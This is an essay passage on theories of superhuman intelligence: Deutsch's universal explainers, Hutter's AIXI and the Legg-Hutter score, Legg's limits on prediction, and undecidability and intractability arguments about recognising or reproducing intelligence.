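### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are *universal explainers*, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He replies to Rees's remark about the chimpanzee. If the limited "capacity" of human brains means limited speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Brains are already universal in Turing's sense, so with enough time and storage they can run any program. If limited capacity instead means that other minds could understand things that people couldn't understand with any amount of help, Deutsch thinks the claim amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he considers no better than believing in myths.

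Deutsch guesses that every true AI would also be a universal explainer, and therefore a person. It might think faster and remember more than a human, but it would differ only in degree. Humans would not be in the position of Vinge's dog, which remains a dog however fast it thinks. On this view, a theory of ordinary human intelligence would also be a theory of superhuman intelligence, because both kinds of mind would create explanations in the same way. Deutsch admits that how humans acquired this ability is still largely unexplained.

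One objection is that a universal Turing machine has an unlimited tape, while people have limited memories and short lives. Deutsch's defenders can reply that people make more storage whenever they need it, but more storage doesn't give anyone more time to read. Someone reading 300 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about 6.3 billion words in sixty years. If the shortest adequate explanation of some mind were longer than that, no single person could read or check all of it, and lack of time would prevent understanding as effectively as lack of ability.

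Running a program is also different from understanding it. The clerk with the pencil could in principle work through a superintelligent program without understanding it, just as with Deep Blue's. In Prospect's *What are the limits of human understanding*, Rees accepts that any process is in principle computable but denies that computing something means comprehending it. Turing's result therefore implies only that people could very slowly imitate any computable mind.

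Deutsch needs his comparison with myths to show that people could also understand any such mind, but the comparison seems hasty. Monkeys can't understand electrons, and that doesn't make electrons supernatural. McGinn likewise insists that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that we happen to be unable to understand. Deutsch can answer that people are universal explainers and monkeys are not, but that assumes what he set out to prove.

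Fodor believed that human understanding has limits, but he made a complaint similar to Deutsch's. He asked what difference there is between having no explanation of consciousness and having one that only God can understand. If a superhuman machine had the explanation, the difference could be visible, since the machine might use it to build devices that work.

Horgan calls Deutsch's view delusional because people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. The same inference would have misled the extraterrestrial anthropologists. But Deutsch's claim is about everything that can be explained, and past successes can't establish it. They show that people can understand a great deal, but there may still be things they can't, so Deutsch has at least as much to prove as McGinn does.

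### Whether a mind can understand its equal

An old doubt about psychology is that no mind can understand a mind as complex as itself. Rees (2010), in *In the beginning*, suggests more cautiously that brains and machines may never understand everything about themselves. He expects research on very complex systems, above all our own brains, to reach the limits of human understanding before physics does. If he is right, ordinary human intelligence is among the hardest subjects in science. He adds that beings in the far future, as different from us as we are from insects, might find brain science easy.

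The usual reasoning is that a mind would have to contain a complete model of the mind it was studying. The model would be as large as the original, so a brain that held one would have no room left to think about it.

However, a system can contain a complete description of itself. Consider this instruction:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

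Anyone who follows this instruction will write it out again in full. Programs can print their own text by the same method, using one piece of text both as instructions and as material to copy. Douglas Hofstadter discusses such programs in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, machines and self-reference. The example shows that size alone doesn't prevent a system from representing itself, although copying is not the same as understanding.

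A theory can also be much shorter than what it explains, just as the program for π is much shorter than a list of the digits. The same may be true for brains. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte. An adult brain has about a hundred trillion connections, and recording a single bit for each would take more than ten thousand gigabytes. The genome is not a theory of the mind, and much of the detail in an adult brain comes from experience. But the comparison suggests that the principles by which brains grow and learn could be much shorter than a description of any finished brain.

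The doubt therefore applies to a complete account of one particular mind, including all its memories and habits. Nobody could hold such an account in their head, whether the mind was an average person's or a superhuman machine's. A general account of how minds work could leave out nearly all of that detail.

Hofstadter treats Gödel-style proofs as a suggestive metaphor for the limits of self-knowledge, not as evidence that people can't understand their own minds. He allows that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain clearly is. But he thinks the brains of giraffes, humans and far smarter beings probably all operate on the same basic principles. Humans might be just below the level of intelligence needed to understand those principles, or already above it. If they are above it, what they learn about their own minds would also apply to smarter minds.

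## A mathematical model of the most intelligent possible agent

In 2000, Marcus Hutter published a definition of the most intelligent possible agent, which he called AIXI. The definition is short. *Universal Intelligence* lists accounts of it that range from two pages to 300. Hutter didn't need a theory of human intelligence to write it, because nothing in it depends on how people think. If the definition is right, humans have already described a mind that no other mind can surpass, and this is the best reason to think that a theory of superhuman intelligence exists.

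AIXI combines a method of prediction with a method of planning.

### Predicting with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff worked out the method of prediction in the 1960s. IQ tests include small prediction problems, such as finding the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But *Universal Intelligence* gives a formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, that also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but gives 58 when k is 5. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. They are applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence.

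*Solomonoff induction* makes this preference exact. It starts with every program that could generate the data and gives each one a weight, which halves with every extra bit of length. If the program for the long formula were 20 bits longer than the program for the even numbers, it would start with about a millionth of the weight. Statisticians call these starting weights a *prior*. When new data arrive, the method discards every program that predicted something else. Programs that give probabilities instead of definite predictions lose weight according to how little probability they gave the data. The method then predicts what comes next by averaging the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

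If a program K bits long generates a string of 0s and 1s, and the method always predicts the digit with more weight, it makes at most K mistakes, however long the string is. Each time it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the weight of the true program, which is 2 to the power of −K, so it can halve at most K times. Leike and Hutter (2015) cite a bound of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. If a program of 1,000 bits can print the binary digits of π, Solomonoff induction would make at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting them and would then predict every remaining digit correctly.

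### Planning in an unknown world

Unlike a predictor, AIXI also acts, and its actions affect what happens next. In each cycle it chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number called the *reward*, which indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show, and keeps the coins if she is right. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If two heads keep coming up, she should suspect that the coins aren't fair and guess two instead.

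AIXI would start this game with every computable environment as a hypothesis, including fair coins, biased coins, and coins that are fair until the hundredth toss. It would give simpler environments more weight and revise the weights by Solomonoff's method. To choose an action, it would consider every possible future: each action it could take, each observation and reward that could follow, its own best response to that, and so on. It would weight the total reward in each future by that future's probability and take the action with the highest expected total.

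Looking ahead matters because the action with the best immediate result can be a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb it for no reward. Sliding down in the next cycle earns sixteen times the reward for one cycle of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward will never climb on purpose.

AIXI explores without needing a separate rule for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that it tries unfamiliar actions when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

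### Scoring every agent on one scale

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same ingredients to define a score for any agent. In *Universal Intelligence* they reviewed many informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The *Legg-Hutter score* expresses this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

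- π is the agent (not the number), which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of these environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
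- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards from all the environments are added together, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the result.

There are infinitely many environments, so the weights can't all be equal, and Legg and Hutter used Occam's razor to choose them.

The effect of the weights is easier to see with only three environments: a coin game with a complexity of 1 bit, a maze with 2 bits and a board game with 3 bits. (Real environments need much longer programs.) A specialist plays the board game perfectly but is nearly useless at the other two, while a generalist is mediocre at all three.

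| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Weighted | Generalist's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Maze | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Board game | 3 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.0375 |
| Score | | | | 0.2 | | 0.2625 |

The generalist has the higher score, although the specialist would win on a plain average, by 0.4 to 0.3. If the board game instead had a complexity of 1 bit and the coin game 3 bits, the ranking of the same two agents would reverse, because the specialist's score would rise to 0.5375 while the generalist's stayed at 0.2625.

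For the same reason, Deep Blue has a very low score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add less than 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment. They don't know how a person would score, but they suggest that a human might not do especially well compared with some machine-learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

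### What AIXI is best at

AIXI has the highest possible score almost by definition, because an agent's score is its expected reward under the prior, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this. As Genewein and colleagues state, AIXI still doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment.

*Universal Intelligence* describes a world in which intelligence is a disadvantage. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. The same happens with the second note and the third. Any intelligent player will soon say yes every time. But the questioner intends to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, and a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI would probably die in this game, even though its choice would be the best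 one given the evidence it had.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence. They describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, which real systems can approach but never reach. They warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model, because AIXI is a way of learning. A fair comparison matches AIXI with a type of network and its training method, or matches a trained model with an AIXI that has already seen the same data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to do better only once the tests are broad enough.

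The report also acknowledges that AIXI is uncomputable, that its standing as the most intelligent agent may depend on the choice of reference machine, and that it can't model itself as part of the world. It adds that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

### No machine can run it

Running AIXI requires the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can calculate. Legg and Hutter add that considering every possible future would be infeasible anyway. Their score can't be calculated exactly either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe it as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a computer can get closer and closer to the true value but never reach it for certain.

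*Universal Intelligence* replies that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one that has no significant pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. If passing those checks were the definition, a sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random even if it had an obvious pattern. Similarly, researchers can keep the uncomputable definition of intelligence and look for better ways to estimate it. One way is to measure complexity by a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the measure computable. José Hernández-Orallo used this idea to build a test of letter puzzles, such as finding the next letter after a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People who took the test got results that Legg and Hutter consider reasonable.

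Leike and Hutter prove that ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. In their version of the score, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so a program could store a table of what AIXI would do in every situation for, say, the first million steps and act arbitrarily after that. But nobody could fill in the table without running AIXI, so the proof gives no way to find such a program. Genewein and colleagues mention methods that do improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for equal gains in intelligence.

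### The choice of reference machine

Hutter himself, writing with Jan Leike, makes the more damaging criticism. The length of a program depends on the *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine that runs it. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as sitting still, and design a reference machine that gives a lot of weight to one environment. As long as the agent sits still, this environment behaves just like the mixture of worlds that AIXI would ordinarily expect. If the agent moves, it never gets any reward again. They call this "hell" and the resulting weights a *dogmatic prior*.

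Suppose AIXI gives 99% of its weight to the environment with hell in it and 1% to the ordinary mixture. If it sits still, it expects a reward of 0.05 whichever is true. If it moves, it gets nothing in the first case and at most 1 in the second, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. It therefore sits still. Both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that doesn't move, so the weights stay the same however long it waits, and it never finds out that moving was safe.

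A small change of machine is enough to cause this. According to Leike and Hutter's formula, the bad machine in this example needs only about seven extra bits to run the good machine's programs. That would raise a predictor's limit on mistakes by about seven, but it can move AIXI from the highest score to almost the lowest. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it nearly the maximum score. Similarly, exchanging two weights in the toy example was enough to reverse the ranking.

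Hutter had proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also show that this property doesn't distinguish AIXI, because every agent has it. For any agent, there are environments that reward its choices and punish the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

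Such a machine is contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude it. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but his calculation turned out to have no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that are easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter expected, but didn't prove, that exchanging one simple machine for another would make little difference for very intelligent agents.

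A different remedy is to make the agent explore more. In 2013 Tor Lattimore defined an agent called BayesExp that eventually performs as well as possible, on average over time, whichever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The criterion is also strange, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap, where nothing it does can improve its situation and even a very low reward is therefore the best possible.

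*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights on more general grounds. It welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. This objection is serious because the formula can't rank agents without weights, and mathematics alone doesn't determine which weights are right.

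### An agent that stands outside its world

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so no environment it considers can contain AIXI or another agent like it. Real minds, however, are part of the world, and other minds in that world try to predict them.

This causes trouble when two such agents meet. Solomonoff's method of learning works if the learner gives some weight to the truth, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. Suppose Ann's hypotheses about Bob don't include the strategy he follows. She can add it, but her best strategy may then change, and Bob's hypotheses may not include the new one. If he adds it, his strategy may change too, and Ann has to start again. They need a set of hypotheses that contains the strategies of agents who use that same set.

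Mathematicians solved this problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world. Each agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include itself, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The paper proves that there is an ideal predictor that can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor.

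Embedded agents can also behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two identical copies of an AI must each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both refuse they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will refuse, because refusing earns more points whatever the other does, so both copies end up with 1. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates.

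Philosophers disagree about which of these agents is rational. Meulemans and colleagues defend the embedded agent's reasoning, which follows *evidential decision theory*. Under this theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Under the more orthodox *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its action causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The description of an ideal mind therefore depends on an unresolved question about rational choice as well as on a reference machine.

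### Whether trained networks approximate the ideal

The theory would matter more if existing AI systems already approximated it, and there is an argument that they do. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called *pretraining*. A model that predicts text better can also compress it further. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, a computer can store that word in one bit, and if it gives a probability of 1/8, the word takes three bits. Solomonoff induction, which prefers short programs, is the ideal limit of this kind of prediction and compression.

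Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining on a vast range of data is a limited approximation of universal compression, and that the approximation improves with scale. They also cite work showing that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. Following AIXI's design, turning a predictor into a general agent would mean adding explicit planning, which developers now attempt by giving models time to search and reason. Genewein and colleagues see this as some support for the view that current methods can go a long way, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

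If they are right, the theory helps explain why training a model only to predict text can give it abilities as different as translation and programming. But the argument has large gaps. Training adjusts a single network step by step rather than weighing every possible program. Text from the internet is also a very unusual sample of computable environments. Most importantly, the argument doesn't show how close any model is to the ideal, or which tasks it will fail. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may improve unevenly, even if an ideal system's score would rise smoothly with computing power. They also acknowledge that today's models still have trouble with continual learning and robust planning.

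### The theory of engines and the theory of minds

*From AGI to ASI* is rather generous to AIXI in comparing it with thermodynamics. Thermodynamics provides a limit that engineers can calculate. No heat engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − C/H of its heat into work, where H is the temperature of its heat source and C is the temperature of its surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. An engine that uses steam at 500°C and a river at 20°C can't be more than 62% efficient. An engineer can measure how far an engine falls short of this limit, and knows that hotter steam would raise it. Nobody can measure how far a mind falls short of AIXI, because neither AIXI's exact score nor the average person's is known.

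Parts of the theory do explain why learning succeeds or fails. The limit on mistakes explains why preferring simple hypotheses works whenever the data follow a simple rule. The dogmatic prior explains one kind of failure, which Leike and Hutter point out also affects many other agents that learn by updating probabilities. People can fail in a similar way. Someone who avoids all dogs because she believes they bite will never meet the friendly ones that would change her mind.

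As a whole, however, AIXI is a specification. It describes the best agent the way "the shortest travel time" describes the best route, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doesn't count it as a simple theory of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score also measures only how well an agent performs, so a machine that looked up all its answers in an impossibly large table would score highly. Somebody who understood AIXI perfectly could examine a superhuman machine or an ordinary person and still not know how either of them thinks. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route, but nobody has found an equivalent procedure for intelligence, and Legg has proved that computable methods of prediction can't be both simple and very powerful.

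## Proofs about what theory cannot do

AIXI has a short definition, but no machine can run it. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no program that a machine can run is both short enough for people to understand and able to learn every pattern up to a high level of complexity, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Other researchers have tried to prove that no procedure can recognise intelligence in every program, and that nobody can feasibly train a machine to behave like a person.

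### A sequence that defeats any predictor

In Legg's paper, a predictor is a program that reads any string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. By this standard, simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns a sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and then continues with 0s forever.

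But no predictor can learn every sequence that a program can print, because there is a recipe for a sequence that it always gets wrong. Run the predictor, write down the opposite of its guess, show it the result, and repeat. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw:

| Digits seen so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
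| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 101010 and so on, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same method would then produce a different sequence that that predictor gets wrong at every digit. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*.

The sequence that defeats a predictor is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program that prints it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few fixed instructions for reversing each guess. Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor. The program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and print that one, so the predictor does no better than chance.

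This argument doesn't rule out Solomonoff induction, because that method isn't a program. There is a sequence it fails to predict, but no program can print that sequence, and the method is guaranteed to succeed only on sequences that a program can print.

### Why powerful predictors have to be long

Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity of more than 1,000 bits. That sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must have a complexity of at least about 1,000 bits. The same reasoning works for any number *n* and gives Legg's main theorem: a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

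He also proved that such predictors exist and need not be much longer than this. For sequences of up to 1,000 bits, his predictor runs every program of that length or less, finds one whose output matches the digits seen so far, and copies its next digit. But some programs get stuck and never print another digit, and the predictor can't always determine whether a program is stuck or just slow. So Legg builds in the number of these programs that go on printing for ever. When that many programs have printed enough digits, the predictor stops running the others. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, so the number takes up about 1,000 bits.

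Nearly all of the predictor's length is in that number. The rest of the design fits into a paragraph and stays the same if the limit rises from 1,000 bits to a million. No short program could calculate the number, because the predictor would then be short too, which the theorem rules out. The number would probably look random if it were written out.

Legg concludes that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist". He calls a theory "constructive" if it amounts to a working method. His conclusion follows from the theorem, but a long description isn't necessarily beyond human understanding. At eight bits a character, 1,000 bits is about the length of a sentence. A million bits is about 20,000 words, which takes just over an hour to read at 300 words a minute. The predictor's design is easy to explain, and the part that can't be shortened is a single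 fact about which programs never stop printing.

### A limit on proof

Legg's next theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. If a consistent formal system can express the claim that a certain predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, then above some threshold for *n* the system can't prove this claim about any predictor, although it is true of infinitely many. Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but doesn't derive the figure.

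The proof resembles the one that Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Consider a program that searches through all the proofs in the system and, if it finds a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence up to a complexity of one million, prints that predictor and stops. The program has to contain the axioms of the system, the instructions for the search, and the number one million, which is twenty digits long in binary. Suppose this takes 5,000 bits. If the system proved only true statements and the search succeeded, a 5,000-bit program would have printed a predictor that no program much shorter than a million bits can print. A system that proves only true statements therefore contains no such proof.

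Legg infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, because we can't discover them through mathematics. He extends this to agents that seek reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it.

The theorem rules out a proof that a particular program works, but it doesn't rule out building the program or explaining it. Anybody who has followed the design of the predictor with the extra number understands why it works when the number is right. An engineer could even build a working version by happening to type in the right number, but above the threshold nobody could prove that it worked. Most explanatory theories explain things without guarantees of this kind. Biologists, for example, can explain why a bird's eye works without proving that it will work in every possible light.

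Nor does the theorem prevent people from proving weaker claims about a predictor, including some impressive ones, as Legg's own paper demonstrates.

### Sequences too slow to compute

Legg describes another predictor that is short, never changes, and learns sequences of any complexity as long as some program can print them quickly enough. After seeing *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and keeps those that print the same *n* digits followed by at least one more. Its prediction is the next digit printed by whichever of these programs comes first in a fixed order. It can work without the number of programs that print for ever because it runs each program for a limited number of steps.

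He proves that this predictor learns every sequence that some program can print quickly enough to reach digit *n* in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point in the sequence onwards. That limit is very generous, since it allows about 10³⁰ steps to reach the hundredth digit. A similar predictor would work with a limit of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps.

The predictor is too slow to use in practice. After only 20 digits, it has to run about two million programs for about two million steps each, which would take more than an hour on a computer that runs a billion steps a second. After 50 digits, a machine that runs a billion billion steps a second would need about 160,000 years to predict the next one. The diagonal argument still applies, so there is a sequence for which the predictor gets every digit wrong. But constructing the sequence that way requires running the predictor, so finding the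 fifty-first digit would also take 160,000 years.

The main theorem therefore depends on sequences that are practically impossible to compute, as Legg acknowledges. Nobody could produce much of such a sequence, so failing to learn it would hardly be a shortcoming in a person or a superhuman machine. A theory of intelligence could leave these sequences out and lose very little.

In realistic cases, both the predictor and the world have limited resources. A weaker form of the diagonal argument still applies, because reversing a guess takes almost no extra computation. For every fast, simple predictor, there is a sequence that defeats it and is almost as fast and simple to compute, so no practical predictor can learn everything that is practical to compute. For example, a predictor that always repeats the last digit is defeated by 101010..., which is very easy to compute.

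The predictor might still learn nearly everything it actually meets, because most of what happens in the world doesn't depend on its predictions. For example, repeating the last observation is a reasonable way to forecast tomorrow's weather, but a terrible way to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who has noticed the pattern. Legg suggests limiting both the predictor and the source of the sequence, and asking how quickly the predictor learns as well as whether it ever does. He doesn't solve this version of the problem and expects it to be much harder to analyse.

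### Recognising an intelligent program

Another supposed limit is on recognizing machine intelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no procedure can decide whether a program is intelligent.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a program will eventually halt. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every question about what a program computes, apart from questions that have the same answer for all programs.

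No test can determine for every program whether it halts, so no test can recognise intelligence in every program either. Any program can be joined to an intelligent program that starts only when the first one has finished. The combination behaves intelligently if the first program halts, and never does anything if it doesn't. A test that recognised intelligence in every program would therefore also show whether the first program halts.

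Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks this conclusion is unproven. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend on which output a program gives for each input, not on how the program computes it. Suppose the first program halts after a billion years. The combination then gives the same answers as the intelligent program, a billion years late, and Rice's theorem treats the two as equivalent. Fox doubts that people would, and gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that took a year over every reply. He conjectures that a machine has to be reasonably fast to count as intelligent, in which case Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question. He is more confident that superintelligence requires speed, since a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity would also have to beat them at bullet chess, in which each player has a minute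 or two for the whole game.

That leaves the question open, because a property that depends on a program's inner workings can also be undecidable. A time limit makes any single test easy to mark, because the examiner can stop the machine when time runs out. But no examiner can give infinitely many tests, and a machine might behave intelligently in the first trillion situations and then fail.

Even if intelligence is undecidable, that only means no single procedure works for every program. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out settling particular cases. For example, a program that prints "hello" and then stops clearly halts.

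People can make progress on an undecidable problem case by case, but the cases may soon become extremely hard. An example from Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates both points, although they use it to emphasise the difficulty. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that halts after leaving more marks on its tape than any other halting machine with the same number of states. No general procedure can identify these machines. In 2016 mathematicians knew the answer for machines with up to four states, and had about forty machines with five states left to resolve. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024 and checked the proof by computer. The winning machine halts after 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the record in 2016 was already more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

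Engineers avoid many of the hard cases by writing programs in restricted forms that let them prove how the programs will behave, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would work for a superintelligent machine, because it would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Fox cites a reply by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people choose what goes into the machines they build, so they don't have to judge an arbitrary machine. But Fox worries that this advantage is disappearing, because developers understand so little about how the most advanced systems work.

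### Learning human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) to have found a limit that applies specifically to human-like minds. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, which scientists could in principle explain, but they deny that anybody could feasibly reproduce it by training a program on data.

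Their claim is about how many steps it takes to solve a problem. A problem is *tractable* if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A problem of size 100 needs about 10,000 steps if the number of steps grows as the square of the size, but about 10³⁰ if it doubles each time the size increases by one.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she wants of situations and what people did in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs a program, within some size limit, that chooses a human-like response slightly more often than chance. If people might do two out of ten possible things in a situation, chance is 20%, and 21% could be good enough. Her method doesn't have to produce such a program every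 time. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove that the task is intractable even under these generous conditions.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of digits and labels each string 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the puzzle is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, assuming a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept.

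Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could feed it the strings and labels as if they were situations and responses, and test the resulting program on new strings. If the program did clearly better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist. They infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which seem human in loose tests but behave differently from people in a vast number of situations.

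Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step in which strings and labels stand in for situations and responses. To solve the puzzle, the learning method has to work on data from any source, whereas Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Records of human chess, for example, consist almost entirely of legal moves.

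Guerzhoy supports this with a test case. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 a neural network learned to classify them well. The proof works equally well if "human behaviour" is replaced by "ImageNet labels", and would then imply that this task is intractable too. Someone could reply that the network somehow solved an intractable problem, so he adds a much easier task, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof would imply that this plainly tractable task is also intractable.

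Guerzhoy's objection seems correct. The proof starts from an arbitrary source of data, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition. They proved that every fast learning method fails on some data. Computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s. Cryptographers, for instance, design codes so that nobody can learn the rule from examples. Like Legg's diagonal argument, which shows that every predictor fails on something, the proof leaves open whether the failures matter in practice.

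A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because a person with pen and paper can follow any procedure, including one for writing in code. Guerzhoy doubts that people really carry out arbitrary procedures, rather than familiar ones and close variations on them. The data might also include their working, which would make the procedure easier to learn. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and would have to account for a method's *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern it learns most easily. For example, the network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits photographs. Perhaps no design suits human behaviour as a whole, but nobody has proved this, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite.

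Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the broader claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour nobody can model, with or without computers, partly because people act in *non-ergodic* environments, where past long-run averages don't reliably predict the future. But people manage to act in these environments without an exact model of them, and a machine could do the same. It also wouldn't have to reproduce a person's behaviour to be as capable as that person.

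### Whether the limits fall between human and superhuman minds

None of these proofs sets a limit that falls between human and superhuman intelligence. If some program could reproduce a person's guesses, the diagonal argument would apply to her too, and she would guess every term wrong in some sequence not much more complex than that program. Legg's threshold of about 1,000 bits is presumably out of reach for any person or physical machine, because a predictor would have to learn sequences that are practically impossible to compute.

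His main theorem gives only the least complexity that a predictor of a given power can have. It doesn't imply that a superhuman mind must be more complex than a human one, and so harder to explain. A human brain, with its lifetime of memories, may be far more complex than its abilities require. In that case, a machine could surpass it and still have a shorter description.

If Rice's theorem made superhuman intelligence undecidable, it would do the same for average human intelligence, because the theorem applies to any ability that some programs have and others lack. People still recognise intelligence in one another every day by watching what others do, without expecting a proof.

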